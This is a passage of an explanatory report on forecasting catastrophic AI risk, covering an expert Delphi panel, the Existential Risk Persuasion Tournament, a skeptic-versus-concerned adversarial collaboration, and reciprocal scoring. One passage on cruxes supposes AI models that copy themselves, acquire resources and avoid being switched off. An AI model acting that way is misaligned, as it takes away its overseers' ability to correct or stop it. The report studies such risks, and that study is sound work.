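A probability spread over five levels can be scored if someone later decides which level of harm occurred. But the Delphi answers also depend on one of two scenarios, and the real world is unlikely to match either. The business-as-usual scenario assumes no new measures against AI risks for five years. Nine months after the first round, the US government had already ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two AI models. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, a panelist who answered 50% can fairly say the forecast assumed no such interventions.

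The other scenario is too vague to check. Saeri and colleagues said only that organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". They left out details such as a share of GDP because a number might have anchored panelists' answers, and they accept that panelists may have imagined different policies. One panelist objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody limits nuclear safety to what is cheap.

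The same panelists also rated both scenarios, so they knew that the mitigation scenario should look better. One noticed a shift of about five percentage points between the scenarios and wondered how much bias there was in choosing such a round number. The estimated benefit of mitigation therefore shows how much panelists think modest efforts would help, and is weak evidence of how much any actual policy would help.

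The team's argument for action could hold even if the panel greatly overestimated the risks. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. If that were ten times too high, the true chance would be about 1 in 500 a year. A nuclear regulator would still find that unacceptable for an accident that killed a million people, but it would be much less shocking for a $100 billion loss. The argument therefore depends more on which kind of catastrophe the panelists had in mind than on how well calibrated they were.

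### The chance of at least one catastrophe

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the 18 risks at 10% or more tend to happen together. Suppose each has exactly a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9^18, or 15%, so the chance of at least one is 85%. If they all happen together or not at all, it is 10%. The table adds two cases in between, in which the risks fall into independent groups and the risks within a group always happen together.

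| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| They always happen together | 10% |
| Three independent groups | 27% |
| Six independent groups | 47% |
| All independent | 85% |

The total could exceed 85% if the risks tended to rule each other out, but they are more likely to occur together, which would lower it. Slattery told Burnham that competition between developers is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", and one panelist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. If an AI company rushed out a system that helped someone build a weapon, the same deaths could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

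The team did not ask panelists for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and nobody can calculate it from their answers because panelists rated only their own fields. The paper warns against reading the 18 figures as a high overall probability, and MIT Sloan reports that the researchers advise against combining them at all. Michael Noetel, another core researcher, put the overall chance of catastrophic outcomes at 10% or more in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). That minimum holds however much the risks overlap. Taken at face value, the averages support a higher minimum of 21.5%, since the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest one.

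### Where the panel agreed

Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus threshold to the five-point ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. They did not apply one to severity, because they thought standard thresholds were unsuitable for answers spread over several levels. The claim that 18 risks exceed 10% therefore describes averages. On severity, the panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Panelists also disagreed about which risks worried them most. Each picked three, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if the picks were random.

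The descriptions of the consensus threshold differ. In the main text, a rating reaches consensus if at least 90% of answers fall within one point of the median and more than 60% fall exactly on it. In the supplement, only more than 50% must fall exactly on the median. The chart captions mention only the 90% condition. If 55% of panelists rated a company's responsibility at 4, 20% at 3, 18% at 5 and 7% at 2, that would be consensus according to the supplement and the captions but not according to the main text.

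The 90% condition alone would be weak in the middle of the scale, where "within one point" covers 2, 3 and 4. Ojanen and colleagues' policy Delphi recorded a high consensus on a question about restricting large AI models, and that question would pass the 90% condition. It would fail both stricter versions because 41% of its answers were on the median. The researchers who surveyed the 272 experts call their threshold conservative, which is fair for the version in the main text.

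Saeri and colleagues found much more agreement at the ends of the scale. Among the vulnerability ratings, 81% of those with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. They take this to mean that experts agree about who is highly vulnerable and are less sure about moderate cases. That is plausible, but the consensus rule may contribute to the pattern. If the median is 5, at least half the answers must be 5, so the condition about answers on the median is easy to meet. A median of 3 can occur with very few answers of 3.

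### Who is at risk and who should act

The panel rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. It gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. The team concluded that the people who could reduce the risks have too little incentive to do so, and that voluntary action by developers will not be enough.

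Saeri and colleagues regard disagreements about vulnerability as largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to a risk. They regard disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, meaning that they depend on values. For example, experts might agree on how a cloud provider's computers contributed to an accident and still disagree about whether the provider should be liable.

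Two comments illustrate the second kind, because new data about fraud would not settle the arguments they make. One panelist argued that holding governments responsible for AI-enabled fraud was like holding judges responsible for crime. Another compared AI developers to knife makers, who would have to sell blunt knives if they had to answer for every stabbing.

The distinction is not sharp, however. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's obligation to act, capability and causal influence. Capability and causal influence are partly matters of fact, so two people could give a company different responsibility scores because they disagree about what it can do. Some disagreements about vulnerability came from the wording rather than the facts. One panelist thought AI users were not really vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, because the attacks target developers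 and deployers even when users suffer the consequences. Another said regulators could not be vulnerable to governance failure, since that would only mean they had done their jobs badly.

Agreement about responsibility also depends heavily on who took part. Only nine panelists worked at frontier AI companies, so the panel's conclusion that developers should bear most of the responsibility mainly reflects the views of people outside those companies. That conclusion may be right, but a panel with more developers might have reached a different one from the same facts.

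The researchers suggest methods such as adversarial collaboration for disagreements that remained after three rounds. Such methods could help with disputes about how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. They are less promising for settling who should pay for the damage, which legislatures and courts will have to decide.

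## What happened when forecasters were rewarded for accuracy and for persuading each other?

The Delphi panelists earned coauthorship for finishing three questionnaires, regardless of their answers. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, could earn money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that their teammates found useful. The organizers hoped that if participants had to defend their forecasts to each other, the forecasts would converge. Most participants barely changed their forecasts, and in 2023 the same researchers ran a smaller project to find out why.

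### Four stages and three kinds of reward

Ezra Karger, an economist who runs the Forecasting Research Institute with Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg, explained the tournament's design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When he and Tetlock applied for funding in 2021, many people took their figures from a table of the philosopher Toby Ord's own estimates in his book *The Precipice*. The organizers wanted several groups to answer the same questions. They spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. Extinction meant that the population fell below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten.

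About 500 people applied, and analysts sorted them by their publications and work history. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample and does not claim that they represent their fields. He also thinks some people from both groups may be missing. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, and three superforecasters told him they would rather not take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

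In the first stage, each participant made forecasts alone. In the second, superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organizers then merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the last stage each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words explaining them.

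The tournament had 59 questions, many of them with several dates, which is probably why the institute later counted 172. Everyone forecast the large risks to humanity. Each participant also got a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024.

The organizers held back part of their grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-run forecasts, calculated with a proper scoring rule. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. For the long-run risks, participants could also earn money by predicting other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

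The organizers took their main estimates of extinction and catastrophe from a separate question, where participants gave their own beliefs and were not paid for accuracy. In that respect, the tournament's best-known numbers resemble those of an expert survey, although the participants had spent months on the subject.

### Where the two groups differed

The table shows the median estimates at the end of the tournament. "Experts" means specialists in the given risk, except in the estimates for all causes together, where it means every expert in the tournament.

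| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | almost the same |

The groups agreed about natural causes, where the distant past gives some idea of how often they occur, but disagreed about dangers that have no such record. Their agreement about natural causes counts against the simple explanation that the experts exaggerated every small risk.

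On AI, the experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen at all, which the experts thought six times as likely. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives the rough chance that an AI catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone, about 25% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. Ratios of medians are only a guide, but they suggest the groups had fairly similar views about how bad an AI catastrophe would be.

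The experts and superforecasters were also closer on how fast AI would improve than on how dangerous it would become. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. When the superforecasters assumed in a follow-up survey that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median forecast for extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' forecast without that assumption.

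The groups were much further apart on the economy. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. A forecaster can accept that AI will soon do remarkable things and still expect companies, regulators and habits to slow its effects. Karger thinks this difference explains much of the disagreement about risk.

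### How far four months of discussion moved them

The experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. All of the narrowing came from the experts, because the superforecasters' median moved slightly away from theirs.

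The most useful of these measures depends on how the forecasts are used. The ratio matters to someone who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the damage it would cause, because the groups' forecasts give answers that differ eightfold. Someone who wants to keep the risk under a fixed limit, such as 1%, needs to know whether each group's forecast is above or below it.

The experts' estimate fell by half, but even that is weak evidence of persuasion. Karger says that news about AI safety during those months could also have caused the drop, and he warns that the usual test of statistical significance treats the forecasts as independent, although the participants had been talking to each other.

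In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the expert median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that the departures distorted the final estimates much, because those who stayed hardly changed their answers and he thinks those who left would not have changed theirs either.

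OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament ended and GPT-4 the following March. The institute asked some of the participants in May 2023 whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and according to Astral Codex Ten most did not.

The tournament can't show what effect the rewards had, because the organizers did not run a comparison group that argued without them. Participants may have changed their forecasts even less without the rewards, or the rewards may have encouraged them to write polished defenses of positions they already held.

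### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. Forecasters who will get feedback soon have a reason to search for their mistakes, because they will look foolish if they are wrong. When the answer won't come until 2100, that pressure disappears, and people look for evidence that confirms what they already think. As evidence, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

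The contrast between long-run and short-run forecasts is not strong evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable would answer the same way. The mistakes about other people's forecasts are better evidence because the organizers could check them, but the mistakes show poor knowledge of the other participants, not how anyone weighed the arguments. Both findings are about the worried participants, and the skeptics' refusal to change their forecasts needs explaining just as much.

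The theory makes the testable prediction that people will converge more on questions with early answers. Karger says the tournament had too few early forecasts on the short-run questions to measure convergence from beginning to end, which he considers a flaw in the project.

Small movements can also be reasonable. To go from 0.5% to 6%, a superforecaster needs evidence that is about 13 times as likely in a world where AI will cause extinction as in a world where it won't. Few arguments in a comment thread are that strong, especially when the main ones are already familiar. Giving so little weight to the other group's opinion is harder to justify. A superforecaster who thought the experts' 6% was as likely to be right as their own 0.5% would have moved to a little over 3%, but the group's median fell.

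Participants had more practical explanations. One wrote in the online discussion that a single forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes, and that others often commented more than a week later, when the reasoning was no longer fresh. The teams had about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and this participant would have preferred three to five people. Another could not recall ever changing their mind through an online comment thread, as opposed to a conversation, and wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that team identity had made both sides more stubborn. This is plausible, given that the organizers had each side work separately before the two met, but they did not test any other order.

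Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, blamed the number of questions. In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says the organizers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which made the problem seem solvable. But he thought the person probably had several other doubts that never came up.

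McCluskey also thought that he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only a small part of the tournament, so his impressions can't settle how good the experts were. About 42% of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect involvement in that movement rather than specialist knowledge.

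Karger followed the discussions as they happened and found them very uneven. Some exchanges were excellent, and others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Repeatedly, an expert would cite Ord's estimate, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and the exchange would stall. He now thinks the organizers should have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute planned to survey about 100 experts instead of asking them to argue online for four months.

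Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Some may simply be pessimists, but someone who thinks AI will make biological and nuclear weapons more dangerous also has a good reason to raise all three estimates. If the forecasts reflect general views about how fragile the world is, evidence about AI alone probably won't change them much.

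### Scoring the first questions

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups for the first time. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of four questions. Three were about tests of AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

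| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are far from independent, since faster progress in general would make all of them more likely. If they were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', but if they are treated as one surprise, the ratio is only two to four. That favors the experts, though not decisively, and even they had thought each outcome less likely than not.

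The experts' readiness to expect change made their forecasts on climate technology less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Expecting rapid change could explain why the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate.

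Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Both rules do well on such questions. The no-change rule must have failed on the AI tests.

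The median of many participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But it did not beat the trend line, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the assumption of no change.

The researchers had also hoped the scores would show whose view of the long run to trust, but they found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any long-run risk. Karger had predicted a muddled result a year earlier. When he divided participants by how much they feared AI, the most and least worried thirds had given similar forecasts on nearly all the short-run questions, so the outcomes could do little to show which group was more accurate.

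More questions will be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a "yes" would separate the two groups' accuracy more sharply than most of the questions scored so far, although it would not by itself show that AI is dangerous.

In the meantime, the tournament has produced forecasts, with reasons, from different kinds of people about the same carefully defined events. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether scientific progress is worth its dangers, treats these forecasts as the best available estimates of future biological catastrophes, without assuming that they are right. Clancy's results depend heavily on which group's numbers he uses. Karger considers Clancy's study a good use of the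 data. If a decision would be the same at 0.38% and at 3%, the dispute does not matter for it. Otherwise, the decision-maker should admit to being unsure.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

Critics of the tournament had said that people dividing their attention among 59 questions could not engage seriously with any of them. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration on AI alone. Rosenberg led the project, which aimed to understand the disagreement. It is a better test of whether more time and closer argument would have changed the result.

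The organizers chose 11 skeptics from the tournament participants who had given very low estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. They had already been through one long exercise in persuasion and kept their low estimates, so they represented their position well but were probably harder to persuade than most people who hold it. The 11 people on the concerned side were all domain experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the Effective Altruism movement.

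Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls, some of them with outside experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

Participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median estimate was 0.10% among skeptics and 25% among concerned participants at the start, and 0.12% and 20% at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because officials and the public had begun to pay more attention to the danger after GPT-4 came out, not because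 of the skeptics' arguments.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. This matters for the theory that skeptics are skeptical because they don't know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried, but it was unclear whether learning more would change their views. In the adversarial collaboration, 11 skeptics learned a great deal more and hardly changed their views. They were chosen for their low estimates and don't represent the field, but they do show that people can be skeptical for reasons other than ignorance. Karger accepts that critics can always ask for more hours, but says he sees no evidence that a thousand hours would have produced agreement.

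### Looking for the question that would change minds

The organizers asked participants for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by about 2030 and would change what they thought about the risk by 2100. The organizers tested around 40 of these. For each one, participants estimated the probability of a "yes", the risk if the answer was yes, and the risk if it was no.

These answers have to fit together. If *p* is the probability of a "yes", then

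current risk = *p* × (risk if yes) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if no).

The institute gives the example of a concerned person whose estimate is 25% and who thinks a piece of good news has a 20% chance of arriving. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if the news arrived and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Anyone who expects to become less worried on average should already be less worried.

A crux can therefore be expected to narrow the gap between two sides only if they also disagree about how likely a "yes" is. If both give "yes" the same probability, the expected gap in percentage points stays exactly as large as it is now, provided the more worried side remains more worried whatever the answer.

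The best question for bringing the sides together had this feature. It asked whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar body would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance and said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The table combines their answers with invented answers for a concerned participant who starts at 25%.

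| | Chance of "yes" | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic (0.1% now) | 1% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Concerned participant (25% now) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Gap between them (24.9 points now) | | 29 points | 19.9 points |

The skeptic is nearly sure the answer will be "no", and so expects the concerned participant to lower their estimate and the gap between their estimates to shrink to about 20 percentage points. The concerned participant expects the gap to stay at about 24.5 points. If the answer is "yes", the gap would grow in percentage points, but the concerned participant's estimate would be 30 times the skeptic's instead of 250 times.

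The real effect was smaller than in this example. The institute calculated that the METR question could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Participants judged one question at a time, because asking about every combination of 40 answers would have been impossible. Several surprises in the same direction could have a larger effect, so evidence could still change minds by 2030. Karger also points out that nobody knows how well people can predict their own changes of mind.

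The questions that mattered most to one side seldom mattered most to the other. Concerned participants would be swayed by research on making AI systems safe, or by a war between major powers, which might set off a race to build stronger AI. Skeptics would be swayed more by a new technology that could kill everyone, or by an AI system that had deliberately swung a democratic election. Neither side put much weight on AI's near-term economic effects or on most tests of its abilities, although both are common topics in public arguments about AI.

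Each side also said it would learn a lot if people like its own members changed their minds. For the concerned group, that meant AI safety researchers changing their opinion, and for the skeptics, it meant the tournament's superforecasters coming to put the risk at 5% or more. A change of opinion in the opposing camp would matter much less. The institute thinks this is mainly because people expect colleagues they trust to change their minds for good reasons, though it can't rule out deference. Either way, the finding suggests that putting opponents in the same discussion may be an inefficient way to spread a good argument.

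### What still divided them

The two sides agreed about more than one would expect from their estimates. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. When the organizers asked about the next 1,000 years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the skeptics gave a 30% chance of a bad outcome and the concerned group gave 40%.

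Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about timing. But this question differs from the main one in both its deadline and its definition of harm, and either difference could explain why the answers are closer. If the skeptics spread their 30% evenly over the period, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 20 times their estimate of an existential catastrophe by that date. So they must expect most of the danger to come in later centuries, or think that most of the bad futures would fall short of extinction or permanent collapse. Both are probably true to some extent.

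Other answers support the idea that timing matters. The organizers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of regulation, coordination or cost, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

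The skeptics and the concerned participants had different ideas about what normally happens. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human being would be very difficult. The concerned participants started from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent one, such as humans, has often wiped out others. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future and wanted demonstrations. No event before 2030 is likely to show which starting point is better, though a demonstration of dangerous behavior would be the kind of evidence the skeptics wanted.

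This is much more precise than the tournament organizers' explanation of why their two groups differed. Researchers know which kinds of safety test would interest both sides, and they can measure how new questions compare with those already tried. The institute has invited readers to submit better questions.

Some of the skeptics also did not find their low estimates reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. Karger suspects that groups who disagree tenfold about the danger might still support many of the same rules for AI companies. He suggests that researchers spend less effort on making the probabilities converge and ask about the policies directly.

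## How can forecasters be rewarded when the answer will not be known for decades?

The organizers of the 2022 tournament could pay for accuracy only on questions that would resolve by 2030. A prize that might be paid in 2100 gives forecasters little reason to work harder today. Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 ways to pay for answers that nobody can check in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, and gives the example of a company that wants to know its chance of going bankrupt next quarter. An adviser who expects to be paid for accuracy after the quarter ends should say zero whatever the true risk, because the company can pay only if it survives. Forecasters of human extinction have the same incentive to say zero, because they can be paid only if humanity survives.

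For its long-run questions, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory and reports two studies of the method.

### Paying people to predict each other

The organizers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups that cannot communicate. Everyone forecasts the same event. The organizers then pay each forecaster according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median, with smaller distances earning more. If group B's median is 2%, a member of group A who said 3% is off by one point and a member who said 6% is off by four, so the second error counts 16 times as much. The organizers can calculate the scores within days, even if the event is decades away.

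The method depends on what forecasters think of each other. A forecaster who thinks the other group is skilled and honest can best predict its median by estimating the truth as well as they can. But forecasters can also match each other without regard for the truth, as Karger and colleagues show with an example.

Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must each forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can say 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a large prize if all three give the same answer and nothing otherwise. Agreeing on any of the three answers is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If the others say 0, Anna loses the prize by doing the modeling and reporting 500 million. The organizers can't tell which equilibrium the forecasters have reached, because they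 don't know what answer serious modeling would give.

Everyone will give the careful answer if four assumptions hold. First, Anna always does the work, whatever the others do. Second, Bob and Charlie know that someone like her is taking part, though they needn't know who. Third, the prize is worth the effort. Fourth, everyone believes that careful people would all arrive at the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modeling too.

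Karger and colleagues note that one careful forecaster among a million would be enough for the method to work, but only because everyone loses the prize if a single forecast doesn't match. In the version they recommend using in practice, the target is the other team's median, which one careful person hardly moves. If 11 of the 12 people on a team say 0, the other team does best by saying 0 too. This version therefore works only if forecasters believe that most of the others are careful.

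### Reasons to report something else

A forecaster who expects the other group to be too optimistic has a reason to make their own forecast more optimistic. Karger and colleagues argue that this makes little sense when the other group's members have a record of good calibration.

Private information is a harder problem. Suppose a forecaster has read a revealing article in a language few people know. Reporting what it implies will hurt the forecaster's score if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody does is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But the other team's median won't move much unless the finder convinces about half the team, which is why Karger and colleagues want large teams that share information freely.

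They suggest discouraging laziness by requiring visible contributions to the discussion and giving prizes for good explanations. They also suggest anonymity and more than two teams, to make it harder for friends on opposite teams to agree on their answers in advance.

Their formal model has forecasters who care both about the truth and about matching the others, and it concludes that they will report honestly. But it assumes that forecasters begin with no shared expectation at all. Adding a well-known published figure changes the result. Suppose an honest forecaster would move a fraction *w* of the way from that figure toward what their own research suggests, and let *π* be how much they care about matching the others relative to being right. If everyone reasons the same way, each will report moving only a fraction

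*k* = *w* / (1 + *π*(1 − *w*)).

If the published figure is 1%, a forecaster's research points to 9%, and the weight *w* on that research is a half, the honest forecast is 5%. If the prize matters four times as much to the forecaster as the truth, the weight falls to *k*, which is a sixth, and the forecaster reports 2.3%. The forecaster reports a lower number because they expect the others' research to have pointed to figures closer to 1%, and expect the others to shade their answers too. With a very large prize, everyone repeats the published figure.

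### A randomized comparison of three aims

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,479 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups and later excluded those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers, leaving 1,284. In the first group, the five people closest to the actual outcomes won $100 each. In the second, the prizes went to the five closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third group knew that nobody would score their answers, and a lottery decided who won. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions separately.

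The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, measured from the unscored group's average. Lower is better. The unscored group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raise its average.

| Group | People | Error of the central estimate | Error over the whole range of estimates | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
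| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On central estimates, the two scored groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.40), and both did better than the unscored group. Over the whole range, which included each person's low and high estimates, the group scored against outcomes did somewhat better than the group scored against superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring (*p* = 0.03). Reciprocal scoring compares less favorably on averages than on medians. On average, it produced two thirds as much improvement as ordinary scoring on central estimates, and just over half as much on the whole range.

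This is close to a randomized test of asking forecasters to be right, to match experts, or just to give an opinion. The group asked just for an opinion made the worst forecasts. But the groups' instructions differed in more than the aim. Karger and colleagues asked this group, which was unscored, to answer as they would when talking with friends, and told the other two groups that the study was looking for new superforecasters.

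Lehmann points out that the participants predicted a separate elite panel, whereas in standard reciprocal scoring two similar groups predict each other. The instructions also said that superforecasters are very accurate, so being as accurate as possible was the best way to win. Participants who believed this had no reason to look for a number to coordinate on. The participants' forecasts were not especially close to the panel's either. Their median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, compared with 117,000 for the unscored group and 75,000 for the superforecasters. The prize seems to have worked by making people try harder.

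Simply telling people that honest answers will be rewarded can improve their answers. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, people making real donations from their earnings gave 44%, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. A third group also answered hypothetically but was told that a scoring system rewarded honest answers. They said they would give 47%, even though the researchers had not explained how the system worked.

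In another experiment, pairs of players won money over many rounds when their reports agreed in the right way. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and people paid a fixed fee were more truthful. Lehmann cautions that cheating was easy in this game and honest reporting took no effort. In a more encouraging 2025 study of unlikely events, Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts made them more accurate than offering no reward, and about as accurate as scoring them against outcomes. Lehmann finds the evidence for all such methods too sparse and weak to recommend them yet for science, policy or business.

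Ordinary accuracy contests also give people reasons to misreport. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know it exactly, because they should expect answering to worsen their average. Prizes for the top few places encourage people to exaggerate, and Karger and colleagues' experiment had this flaw because it paid only the top five in each scored group. Contests that compare forecasters also discourage them from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen think that someone who copied the community's median without thinking on Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, could reach the top 100 within months.

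### Thirteen pandemic policies

The second study used reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could never be known. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen people with strong forecasting records predicted US deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then under each of 11 policies and two policy bundles.

Karger and colleagues told forecasters to assume that each policy began immediately. Otherwise, a forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still predict more deaths if the government requires masks, because governments are more likely to require them when many people are dying. Forecasts of AI risk "if regulation passes" can mislead in the same way, because a frightening accident may cause the regulation to pass.

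The teams could not communicate, but they ranked the policies in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020). Both thought that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order together would save the most lives. Later research supported their view that banning large gatherings and tracing contacts do relatively little. It gave weaker support to their top single policy, stay-at-home orders, though the orders in the question were stricter than most real ones.

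The forecasts of total deaths are more worrying, because they could be checked and were too low. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, but the United States had already recorded nearly 317,000 by late September. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The two teams had drawn on much the same published models, so they could make the same mistake and still agree.

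In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. Asked for their reasons, seven people said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and four said they had thought the other team might be biased. This is modest coordination, and the forecasters had no published figure to coordinate on.

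### Forecasters who start from different views of AI

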